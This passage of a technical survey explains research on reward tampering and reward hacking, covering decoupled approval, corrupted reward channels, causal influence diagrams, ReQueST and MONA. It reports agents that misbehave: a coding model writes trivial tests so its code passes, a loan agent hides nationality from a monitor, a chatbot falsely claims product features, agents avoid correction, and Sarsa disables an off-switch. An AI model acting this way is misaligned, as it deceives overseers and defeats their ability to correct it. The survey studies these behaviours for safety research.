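| Low tampering | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

The good action scores 1 point higher than tampering in both periods. But the queried actions are drawn from the same changing policy as the actions the agent takes, so 90% of the queries about tampering fall in the high-tampering period, when scores are inflated. Tampering's average score is therefore 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Only 10% of the queries about the good action fall in that period, so its average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. An algorithm that pools the scores from both periods rates tampering much higher than the good action.

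Statisticians call this confounding. The policy affects both what the agent does and what it asks about, so the two are correlated over training even though they are independent at each step. Uesato and colleagues saw the consequences in their learning curves. While tampering had the higher estimate, the agent nearly always tampered, so its occasional queries about the good action scored about 11 and slowly raised the good action's estimate. Once the good action had the higher estimate, the agent stopped tampering and asked mostly about the good action, which now scored 1. The good action's estimate then collapsed, and the agent went back to tampering.

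*Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving more weight to scores for improbable queries. The algorithm divides the step size by the probability of the query:

α = α₀ / (M × π(k | s))

Here α₀ is the initial step size and M counts visits to the state. A query with a probability of 0.1 moves its estimate nine times as far towards a new score as one with a probability of 0.9, but the agent sends it one-ninth as often. The agent therefore updates every estimate at the same average rate, α₀ / M. In the example above, the correction gives both periods equal weight for both queries, which restores averages of 6 for the good action and 5 for tampering. The method also keeps a minimum exploration rate for queries, so that dividing by a query's probability never produces a step size above 1.

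With this correction, each estimate moves on average towards its own true approval plus an expected corruption that is the same for all of them. Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between any two estimates converges to the true difference in approval, so the agent ends up ranking actions as the supervisor does. The proof covers a finite number of states and actions, with a separate estimate for each.

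They ran each Q-learning method 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the good action had the higher estimate on more than 80% of steps:

| Method | Runs favouring the good action |
|---|---|
| Decoupled approval with importance sampling | 98% |
| Decoupled approval without importance sampling | 15% |
| Ordinary Q-learning on approval | 0% |

In the remaining 2% of runs with the correction, the good action still led on more than half of the steps. Without the correction, the outcome depended on the starting estimates. If the estimate for tampering started slightly below the one for the good action, the agent often learned the good action, because it rarely tampered on the same step that it asked about tampering. Ordinary Q-learning tampered even from that start. Decoupling alone offers some protection if the agent seldom tampers at first, but a designer who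 tested only from favourable starting points could miss the failures from other starting points.

The same problem occurs outside decoupled approval. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so an agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect. In three out of five runs, Q-learning agents still cooperated 80–90% of the time. They usually repeated their previous action, so most of the scores for cooperation came just after they had cooperated, when rewards were higher. Policy gradient agents almost never made this mistake.

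Policy gradients avoid this problem because the factor ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, which already divides by the probability of the query. Each score also adjusts the current policy directly instead of entering a running average. An implementation that stores queries and learns from them later would need to record each query's probability at the time the agent drew it. The correction may also be less effective with neural networks. In the 3D simulator REALab, the Q-learning version tampered more than the policy gradient version even with importance sampling.

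### When corruption depends on the query

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that some restriction on the corruption is unavoidable, but the two parts of the assumption that corruption is additive and query-independent are not equally important.

Many rating scales have a maximum, so tampering may overwrite a score instead of adding to it. In the two-action example, suppose tampering sets the score to 10 whichever action is queried. Queries about the good action then average (1 − p) × 1 + 10p, and queries about tampering average 10p. The gap shrinks from 1 to 1 − p, so learning slows as tampering becomes more common, but training still favours the good action. Corruption that reverses the sign of scores is more dangerous, because the gap becomes (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p and training favours tampering once the agent tampers more than half the time.

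Query-specific corruption can be worse still. Suppose that tampering adds 10 to queries about tampering and nothing to queries about the good action. An assistant might achieve something like this by persuading its user that attempts to influence their ratings are helpful. A query about the good action now always scores 1. A query about tampering scores 10 if the agent has also tampered on that step and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 10p:

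| Probability of tampering p | Query about the good action | Query about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

With decoupling, the expected update to the log-odds of tampering is p(1 − p)(10p − 1), where p is the probability that the agent tampers. Below p = 0.1 the update is negative and tampering fades, while above p = 0.1 tampering reinforces itself. Under ordinary training the scored action is always the action taken, so tampering scores 10 and is reinforced whatever the value of p.

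In general, if tampering has an approval g below that of the good action and adds b only to the scores of queries about itself, training reinforces it once p > g/b. Any amount added to all queries cancels out. For example, if g were 1 and tampering added 8 to every query and another 2 to queries about tampering, the tipping point would be 1/2. If b were smaller than g, there would be no tipping point. How unevenly the agent can corrupt scores therefore matters more to a designer than how large the corruption is.

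The starting policy also matters. An agent that begins by choosing uniformly among four actions, one of which tampers in this way, has p = 0.25, already past a tipping point of 0.1. An agent that starts by imitating people who never tamper might begin far below the tipping point, but random updates can still carry it past that point. At p = 0.05, the agent tampers and asks about tampering on the same step once in 400 steps on average. With a step size of 0.1, one such coincidence raises the log-odds by 0.1 × 10 × 0.95 = 0.95, which takes p to about 0.12. With a step size of 0.01, p rises only to about 0.055, and most later updates lower it again.

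Uesato and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that a guarantee might still be possible if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such self-aggrandizing actions at each step. They suspect this could help explain why their method works in REALab, where the assumption does not hold exactly.

Human supervisors could introduce query-specific errors without deliberate manipulation. Someone who has just watched the agent take an action may score similar queries more generously because the action now seems normal. The score then depends on how closely the query resembles the action, as in the table. Hiding the agent's action from the supervisor until they have scored the query would remove this source of dependence, but not the effects of earlier actions they have seen.

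Decoupling offers no protection if the query itself influences the supervisor. A persuasive description of a bad action gets a high score whether or not the agent takes the action, so the agent has the same incentive to mislead the supervisor as it does under human-in-the-loop approval.

### Compared with scoring the action first

Human-in-the-loop approval handles temporary query-specific corruption better. If the agent proposes to tamper from an uncorrupted state, the human scores the proposal before it can affect anything, so tampering gets its honest score of 0 however often the agent proposes it. At a tampering probability of 0.5, the expected observed scores are:

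| Arrangement | Tampering adds 10 to every query: good / tampering | Tampering adds 10 only to queries about itself: good / tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on approval | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| Human-in-the-loop approval | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The human-in-the-loop scores are also free of the noise that corruption adds to decoupled approval, because the corrupting action has not yet happened.

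This advantage depends on starting in an uncorrupted state. Once tampering has permanently raised the scores for queries about tampering, both arrangements reinforce tampering. Decoupled approval then no longer has a tipping point, because the increase in score does not depend on the agent's current action. A human who scores each action before the agent takes it can refuse the first act of tampering, but in decoupled approval nobody reviews the action the agent takes. The supervisor might give the lowest possible score to a query about deleting the logs while the agent is deleting them.

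Shah makes a related criticism in the Alignment Newsletter: the experiments reset the environment after each episode, which undoes any tampering, but many real changes are permanent. If each act of tampering has a small effect, training only needs to avoid reinforcing the acts the agent happens to try while exploring. If a single act is unacceptable, such as rewriting the source code of the reward function, "the damage has already been done" by the time the method has any effect. Shah is more hopeful about agents that reason about their actions in advance, since removing the incentive might prevent them from tampering even once.

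A designer can combine the two arrangements by requiring prior approval for actions that are hard to reverse and using decoupled approval for the rest. Blocking an action changes what the agent does to the world, but the proof still holds if the decision to block does not depend on the query. The training record must attach the score to the query, not to the blocked action or its replacement.

### Judging actions that the agent never takes

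Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that decoupled approval may be harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine what would have followed from the queried action. In human-in-the-loop approval, the supervisor also judges before seeing any consequences, but an approved action then runs, and its results show whether the judgement was sound. A supervisor who scores a certain kind of database change highly will eventually see some of those changes fail. In decoupled approval, the agent carries out a matching action only by chance, so the supervisor has fewer opportunities to learn from the results.

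*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes feedback on behaviour that a person has observed from feedback on hypothetical behaviour, and warns that hypothetical cases may be unlike anything the agent does. Decoupled approval largely avoids this problem by drawing queries from the agent's own policy in its present state, so the hypothetical actions the supervisor judges are typical of the agent.

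Supervisors also have to judge the queried actions with this particular agent in mind. Draining a tank might deserve a high score for a competent operator who would close the valve in time, but a very low one for an agent that usually forgets. Ideally, approval would reflect what the agent is likely to do next, and so would change as it learns. Uesato and colleagues think people may find such scores unnatural to give, and the scores in their experiments were based on what would follow under near-optimal behaviour. Their supervisor was a trained neural network that could score any action, taken or not, so the experiments do not measure how much harder decoupling makes the task for a person.

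Evidence from a different setting suggests that evaluators who don't see the consequences of an action can misjudge it badly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the shopper could not. A purchase that failed to meet the shopper's requirement had a utility of −1, buying nothing had 0, and a suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When evaluators rated the conversation straight after it ended, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did. When evaluators saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving their rating, utility rose and became positive.

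The obvious remedy is to show the supervisor a simulation of the untaken action, but this can bring reward hacking back. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and a frozen copy of a model then decided whether to grant the loan. The approval for each rewrite was the score of the frozen model's decision. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, so using it raised the score. Even though the second model was frozen, the agent learned to exploit it by hinting at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the frozen model used those hints in its decisions.

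The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the shopping task, the simulated outcome showed whether the product met the customer's needs, which the designers cared about, whereas the loan score rewarded something its designers wanted to exclude. Liang and colleagues also kept the simulation independent of the chatbot's text, so false claims could not improve the simulated outcome. A simulation could therefore help a supervisor judge queries if the designer trusts both its predictions and the measure of success, and if the agent cannot influence either. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to rely on the overseer's forecasts when future systems may find strategies people do not understand, and to deal with misleading single actions by other means.

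If a supervisor's forecasts are merely poor, the agent may fail at its task without tampering. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the perfect approval scores in that environment with scores from a learned model. In small pilot runs, the best version showed no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The study scored the agent on the actions it took, so a decoupled version might do better or worse.

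## Autonomous methods that do not ask about each action

Human-in-the-loop approval and decoupled approval need a supervisor to score individual actions throughout training. Other methods give the agent a reward function, or have it learn one, and let it choose its own actions. The supervisor might evaluate some situations, correct the reward function occasionally, or label imagined behaviour before the agent starts work. The agent may still gain by corrupting the reward function, its inputs or the feedback that shapes it, so each method tries to remove one of these incentives.

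### Checking a reward from more than one place

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes a house robot that discovers it gets the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because doing so short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot has no evidence that this reward is the corrupt one, rather than the reward it could get for baking cakes.

The paper turns this into an impossibility proof. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function hides the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves identically. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so doing well in one world means doing badly in the other. An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows which world it is in. If every reward function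 and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough. The paper constructs worlds with at most two corrupt states, where the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can settle permanently in a state with the lowest true reward, because each state is "self-observing" (the agent learns a state's reward only while in that state). The robot observes the reward for showering only in the shower, where the sensor is faulty, so it gets no observations from other states that could contradict the faulty reading.

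*Decoupled reinforcement learning* lets the agent learn about the rewards of states other than its current one. Decoupled approval applies a similar idea to actions. In the paper's smallest example, two states, A and B, each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts its observations.

| Method | Observed in A | Observed in B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
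|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | A = 0 | B = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled reinforcement learning | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | (0, 1) |

The ordinary agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both observations false. The decoupled agent can rule out everything except (0, 1), because any other answer would mean both states were corrupt.

If the observations in A and B disagreed, the agent could not tell which was correct, but an observation from a third state would resolve the disagreement. Suppose the robot learns in the kitchen and in the hallway that showering has a reward of 0, but observes a reward of 1 in the shower. If at most one of these places is corrupt, the true reward is 0. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's reward by observing it from more than 2q states, or from one state it knows to be safe,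 such as the laboratory where it was built.

Cross-checking in this way tolerates arbitrary errors, including the query-specific corruption that the proof for decoupled approval excludes, but only in a limited number of states. An agent that permanently rewrites its stored evaluations would corrupt every later state, making the majority wrong. The paper leaves open what happens when the agent can change the corruption function itself. Cross-checking is therefore better suited to faulty sensors than to an agent that can take over the whole channel.

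Sources of extra information also differ in how many situations they cover. A person in the laboratory can evaluate almost any situation the agent describes, and stories can convey the value of situations far from the agent's own. Watching a person act reveals less, because each action mostly shows how that person values the states they can reach from where they are. The paper describes an agent that misperceives a person's actions in one state, concludes that the person likes being there, and stays.

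When cross-checking is impossible, the paper suggests *quantilisation*, in which the agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of choosing the one with the highest. This helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In a test on a grid with one corrupt tile (observed reward 1, true reward 0) and four goal tiles (true reward 0.9), Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.009. The quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.77 with the best of three thresholds. With only one goal tile, its best average was 0.38.

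### Tracing the paths from actions to reward

Cross-checking is meant to recover the true reward from corrupt observations. Everitt and colleagues instead look for designs in which a perfectly competent agent would have no reason to tamper. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which show the agent's decisions as squares, the quantities it maximises as diamonds and everything else as circles. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision.

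*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can change its utility by influencing that variable. The test here is whether clicks would change if the user saw the same post but held the opinions that different posts would have produced. If the user would click 30% of the time with their present opinions and 50% with more polarised ones, the system has an incentive to polarise them.

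Such an incentive requires a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the agent's utility. Here the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks. The designer could remove this path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a fixed model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system could still change the user's opinions, but would gain nothing from doing so.

The lack of a path rules out an incentive only if the designer has drawn every relevant arrow, and a path shows only that an incentive is possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives, which concern what would benefit an optimal policy, from intentions, which concern why an agent chose its policy. An agent without a control incentive can still tamper by accident.

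Everitt and colleagues apply the diagrams to several kinds of tampering:

- *Reward function tampering* changes the program that calculates the reward, for example by rewriting its source code.
- *Feedback tampering* influences how people train or update that program. An agent might design its own update and install it in place of the manufacturer's. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a form of reward function tampering.
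- *Input tampering* leaves the program intact but gives it false information. A self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

An ordinary agent chooses the plan that will bring it the most reward, whichever reward function is in place when each reward arrives. In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent simulates the results of each plan and scores all of them with the function it has now. If S is the state of the world and Θ is the reward function, the totals at time k are:

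Ordinary agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

Current-function agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Suppose the grid with changeable weights holds one diamond and two rocks, and the weights start at their correct values of +1 and −1. If the agent flips the weight for rocks and pushes everything into the goal area, it receives 1 + 2 = 3 per step, compared with 1 for the diamond alone. Under the current weights, the same plan is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so a current-function agent leaves the rocks where they are. Such an agent gains nothing by corrupting later scores through changes to the reward function. It also gains nothing by overwriting scores after it acts, because it calculates its own scores from simulated states.

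The method can also make an agent resist correction. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of the grid where the reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first, and visiting the user's tile corrects it. An agent that anticipates how a new function would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as though its current function will govern all its future actions has no reason to avoid the user or change the weights, and ends up gathering diamonds.

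These are predictions about optimal agents, but they fit the off-switch experiment by Langlois and Everitt, in which Empirical Sarsa disabled the switch and Q-learning did not. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa naturally anticipate changes to their goals, while Q-learning may ignore them. An agent that ignores such changes is easier to correct, but it does not protect its reward function from accidents. If the shortest route to a diamond crosses a weight tile, the agent has no reason to avoid the tile. The choice between the two versions depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental changes or about an agent that resists deliberate ones.

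Both versions assume that the reward function is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or agents could read the function, an agent might change it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. Both also assume that the function scores states of the world and not future versions of itself. The version in which the agent anticipates changes to the function also assumes that the function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

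This does not correct flaws in the current reward function. The robot arm that flipped a Lego block would still flip it, because its existing reward function gave that plan a high score.

### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

A current-function agent does not prepare for corrections. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to arrange *uninfluenceable learning*, in which the agent expects to learn more about its goal but cannot choose what that goal turns out to be.

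In *direct learning*, the agent treats the reward function the user intended as a fixed unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and that the user names the right one 90% of the time. If the user says "diamonds", the agent becomes 90% confident that the goal is diamonds. If the agent instead forces the user to say "rocks", the answer is the same whatever the user wants, so the probability should stay at 50% and the agent gains nothing by tampering with the feedback.

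This works only if the agent knows that a forced answer is uninformative. If the designer models the answer as sincere, the agent becomes 90% confident in the wrong goal. The agent cannot discover this mistake from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. The designer must specify in advance how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible goal, including feedback that the agent has corrupted.

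A direct learner also has a reason to seek better evidence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes this incentive for information from an incentive for direct control. The incentive for information is usually desirable, and on the grid it leads the agent to visit the user as soon as possible. But Everitt and colleagues warn that it could also lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

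In *counterfactual* learning, the agent pursues the reward function that the user's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. On the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the weights, so it gathers diamonds. An assistant that can get its user addicted to games would act on the preferences the user would have had without the manipulation.

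The agent has to predict events that never happened, which requires an accurate model of how the user gives feedback. If the agent's behaviour causes an unexpected problem and the user changes its goal in response, the agent may also ignore this genuine correction because the safe policy would not have caused the problem.

To reduce this danger, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns about its goal but ignores possible changes to the learning process when it plans. Such an agent has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process, for example with one that always returns the current reward function.

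### Protecting the inputs

An agent with a secure reward function can still feed it false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area, so the agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fakes and then going there.

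One solution is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations, so that the reward function can account for the agent having added the fakes. If some fixed policy reliably completes the task, a function that rewards the agent only for following that policy would prevent input tampering. But a designer who knew the policy could program the agent to follow it. A useful reward function would have to recognise many ways of completing the task.

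The other solution is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera image. The agent can later clear the fakes from its view, so to predict what it will see, it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. The reward function has to interpret these beliefs correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. If the belief is the internal state of a neural network, people may not know what its numbers mean.

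Everitt and colleagues did not test any of these designs experimentally. The code for the grid with changeable weights is public as part of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits these environments with language models.

### Having people judge imagined behaviour

All these planning methods need a reward function worth following. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, train one before the agent acts on it. As in human-in-the-loop approval, people judge behaviour before it happens, but they finish judging before deployment, and the agent then acts without waiting for them. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

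1. A neural network learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, using recordings of earlier behaviour.
2. The algorithm uses this *world model* to generate imagined sequences of behaviour.
3. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and their average prediction becomes the reward model.
5. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied, and then deploys an agent that plans with both models.

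The algorithm looks for four kinds of imagined behaviour. The first is behaviour with a high predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking so that the person can correct the label before an agent exploits the mistake. The second is behaviour with a low predicted reward, which provides examples of danger. The third is behaviour on which the networks disagree, and the fourth is behaviour unlike anything the person has already labelled.

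Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users who always gave correct labels. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in testing. At first, the reward model wrongly predicted that moving past the goal was good, but the labels on imagined behaviour corrected this. The final model correctly classified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models were trained only on real behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time. But when training and testing began from the same place, ReQueST did no better than these alternatives and sometimes did worse.

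*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring three-dimensional arenas to provide data for the world model, and 10 hours scoring video clips generated by that model. The agent's task was to eat three apples. In one version, the distance between two blocks determined the observed reward, as in REALab. An ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and it collected hardly any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, although it still sometimes touched the blocks, especially in small arenas.

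This is direct evidence that judging imagined behaviour can prevent tampering, but the tampering in the experiment was easy to recognise because Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to give negative scores whenever the agent came close to a red block. The researchers acknowledge that future systems may find ways to tamper that people cannot recognise. People would then give good scores to imagined tampering that looks harmless, and the agent would plan to carry it out.

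In another version, the danger was falling off the edge of the arena. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average and had between 3 and 20 times fewer accidents during training than an ordinary agent. The ordinary agent ate all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge. Contractors caused all the accidents in ReQueST's training, through mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every unsafe recording and retrained the models, the final agent was about as safe as before. A world model may therefore not need examples of disasters if people can recognise states that come close to them.

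Some dangers arise without such warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe situation can become unsafe almost instantly. They suggest training the world model on plastic cups, in the hope that it will generalise. Tampering can be equally abrupt, because a single command may overwrite a reward file. A world model trained without examples of the file changing may not predict the command's effect, so people would not see that effect in the imagined behaviour.

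The accuracy of the world model also limits how much people can check before deployment. In principle, they could run the finished agent inside the model and watch for tampering, but the models that Rahtz and colleagues trained did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real environment closely enough. When the blocks were out of sight at the start, the model generated blocks in arbitrary places. Planning was also slow. An episode that took a person about 15 seconds took the agent about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines simulating possible actions in parallel.

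Uncertainty estimates can help the algorithm choose what to show people, but they are not always reliable. ReQueST measures uncertainty by how much its reward networks disagree, so it can miss a mistake that they all share. Reddy and colleagues found that choosing queries on which the networks disagreed helped in the navigation task and in recognising handwritten digits, where uncertainty was easy to estimate. In a car racing game with image inputs, the most useful queries were those with the lowest predicted reward, which showed the car leaving the road. A designer who relied only on uncertainty could therefore leave important dangers unlabelled.

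## Choosing how far ahead the agent is trained to look

Human-in-the-loop approval and decoupled approval both rely on myopic optimisation to stop an agent from gaining by corrupting later scores.

Myopic optimisation also removes the incentive to seek out chances to tamper, but not the incentive to take one that is already at hand. Suppose that each step of work has an approval of 1, and that walking to a certain button and pressing it each have an approval of 0, but pressing it adds 10 to the score for that step. An agent one step away from the button can walk over and press it, for a total of 10γ, or work for both steps, for a total of 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 9 for going to the button and 1.9 for working, so the agent goes to the button. At γ = 0, they are 0 and 1, so it keeps working. But if its work happens to take it to the button, pressing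 scores 10 and working scores 1, so it presses the button even at γ = 0.

Uesato and colleagues, whose myopic agents behaved this way in a 3D simulator, conclude that myopic optimisation may be enough on its own if every chance to tamper lies far from the paths a good policy follows. This is hard to ensure when a single action, such as an instruction, can start a long series of smaller operations, one of which may tamper. The approval arrangements therefore still need their separate protection against same-action corruption.

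### Adding the supervisor's forecast

An agent that maximises only its immediate reward learns nothing that pays off later. In Camera Dropbox, the grid where an agent should push one block into a hole, every step before the last push earns −0.01. MONA supplies the missing foresight as part of the score. In each state s, the agent learns to take the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the supervisor's forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. Setting rᴵ to zero trains the agent on approval alone.

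For example, in Camera Dropbox, an agent that is n steps from finishing the task as intended will earn 1 − 0.01n if it does so. Suppose it is three steps from pushing a block in. If it carries on, it gets −0.01 now and a forecast of 0.98, for a total of 0.97. If it turns aside to block the camera, leaving it five steps from finishing as intended, it gets −0.01 now and a forecast of 0.95, for a total of 0.94. The MONA agent carries on because that total is higher.

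An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it will actually receive. If blocking the camera and pushing in both blocks takes 12 steps, the hack is worth 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, about twice as much as the honest plan. The supervisor in this example only has to think that turning away from the hole looks like a waste of time, and does not need to know that a blocked camera allows double scoring.

### What the theorem covers

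Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove their theorem on control incentives under MONA. For an ordinary agent, arrows run from the action to the next state, through all later states, and from each of these states to a reward the agent maximises. Under MONA, the later rewards still occur, but the objective excludes them, so no path through a later state leads to anything the agent maximises.

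Under MONA, the agent can still influence its immediate reward and the forecast, so it has an incentive to corrupt the score for its present action or to make a bad action look promising. If scores arrive after the action has run, the designer still needs decoupling or some other protection against an action corrupting its own score.

Removing the incentive for a multi-step hack does not guarantee good behaviour, because a myopic agent may still stumble on one if the first step happens to score well. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than deliberately optimising for a hack, because few strategies that look good but turn out badly are easy to find by accident. This is an empirical judgement that their proof does not cover. A longer horizon also does not always bring more reward. They construct a small decision problem in which an agent that optimises over one step earns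 91 and one that optimises over two steps earns −91.

If the forecast equals the value of an expert's policy, MONA provably does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the value of the best possible policy, MONA provably finds that policy.

In the second result, "best" means best according to the reward as written, and in Camera Dropbox that policy blocks the camera. A supervisor who predicted the written reward perfectly would therefore teach the agent to block the camera, even with a discount factor of 0. The protection depends on the supervisor forecasting progress on the intended task. In the experiment, the forecast came from a policy for a corrected reward, which gave +1 for the first block and −1 for each further block.

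### Test-driven coding

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same scores for both. The only difference was whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a fixed copy of the model scored from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a penalty for length. This setup imitates work that people cannot fully check, so they rely on the agent for part of the evaluation. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

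After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent that had to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on code that always returned a constant. This code got high observed reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA agents earned less observed reward but did better on the separate tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

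In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why this worked. Trivial tests can be perfectly correct, so a score for correctness alone gives a myopic agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the agent would have no reason to prefer them either, and that the scoring model probably also gave more thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness.

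MONA removes the later gain from setting up a hack, but designers should check that the set-up also lowers the agent's immediate approval. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on what the model tends to try first. Lindner expects human supervisors to give these preparatory steps less approval even without recognising the hack, because the steps "will often look very weird for the task".

### Loan decisions with a monitored summary

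The second environment was the original loan task, in which the same agent rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality and then made the decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any rewrite that mentioned or alluded to nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

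Ordinary agents scored well above 0.4 and received almost no penalties from the monitor. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, so the correct decision stayed the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply because these agents had learned to pass nationality from the first step to the second in a form the monitor did not recognise. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores. The researchers ran each method five times.

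In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality openly, but the ordinary agent still concealed it. They suspect that Gemini was disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The concealment therefore shows that an agent can hide information from a monitor when a later reward makes the information useful, but not that pressure from a monitor teaches agents to hide things.

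The researchers also checked whether the hack needed two coordinated steps. They gave the ordinary agent's rewrites to a fixed model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the fixed model did nearly as well, so the first step accounted for most of the hack's effect. By the end, the agent was clearly better than the fixed model at interpreting the rewrites.

### The camera and the hole

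The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is small enough for exact planning, so the researchers could vary the horizon from 1 step to the full 50. With perfect forecasts and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one block as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera in more of the starting positions.

The researchers then added random noise to the forecasts. This made a horizon of 1 less reliable, so the agent needed to look further ahead to finish the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. When they removed the forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to accomplish anything, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy forecasts, so bad approval can lead to more hacking than no approval.

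Neural networks trained with a policy gradient method showed the same contrast between MONA and ordinary training. The researchers also applied MONA to a network that always hacked, and it learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. Because this network already knew the hack, MONA must have changed what training reinforced rather than just kept the network from discovering the hack.

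Farquhar and colleagues built these environments to provoke hacking, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would matter elsewhere. They also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried colluding but never settled on it, so this environment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

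### Approval that depends on outcomes

For anyone building an approval system, the most important result is that reward hacking returned when a frozen model's loan decisions supplied the approval. This happened even though the discount factor was still 0 and the agent gained nothing from its later actions.

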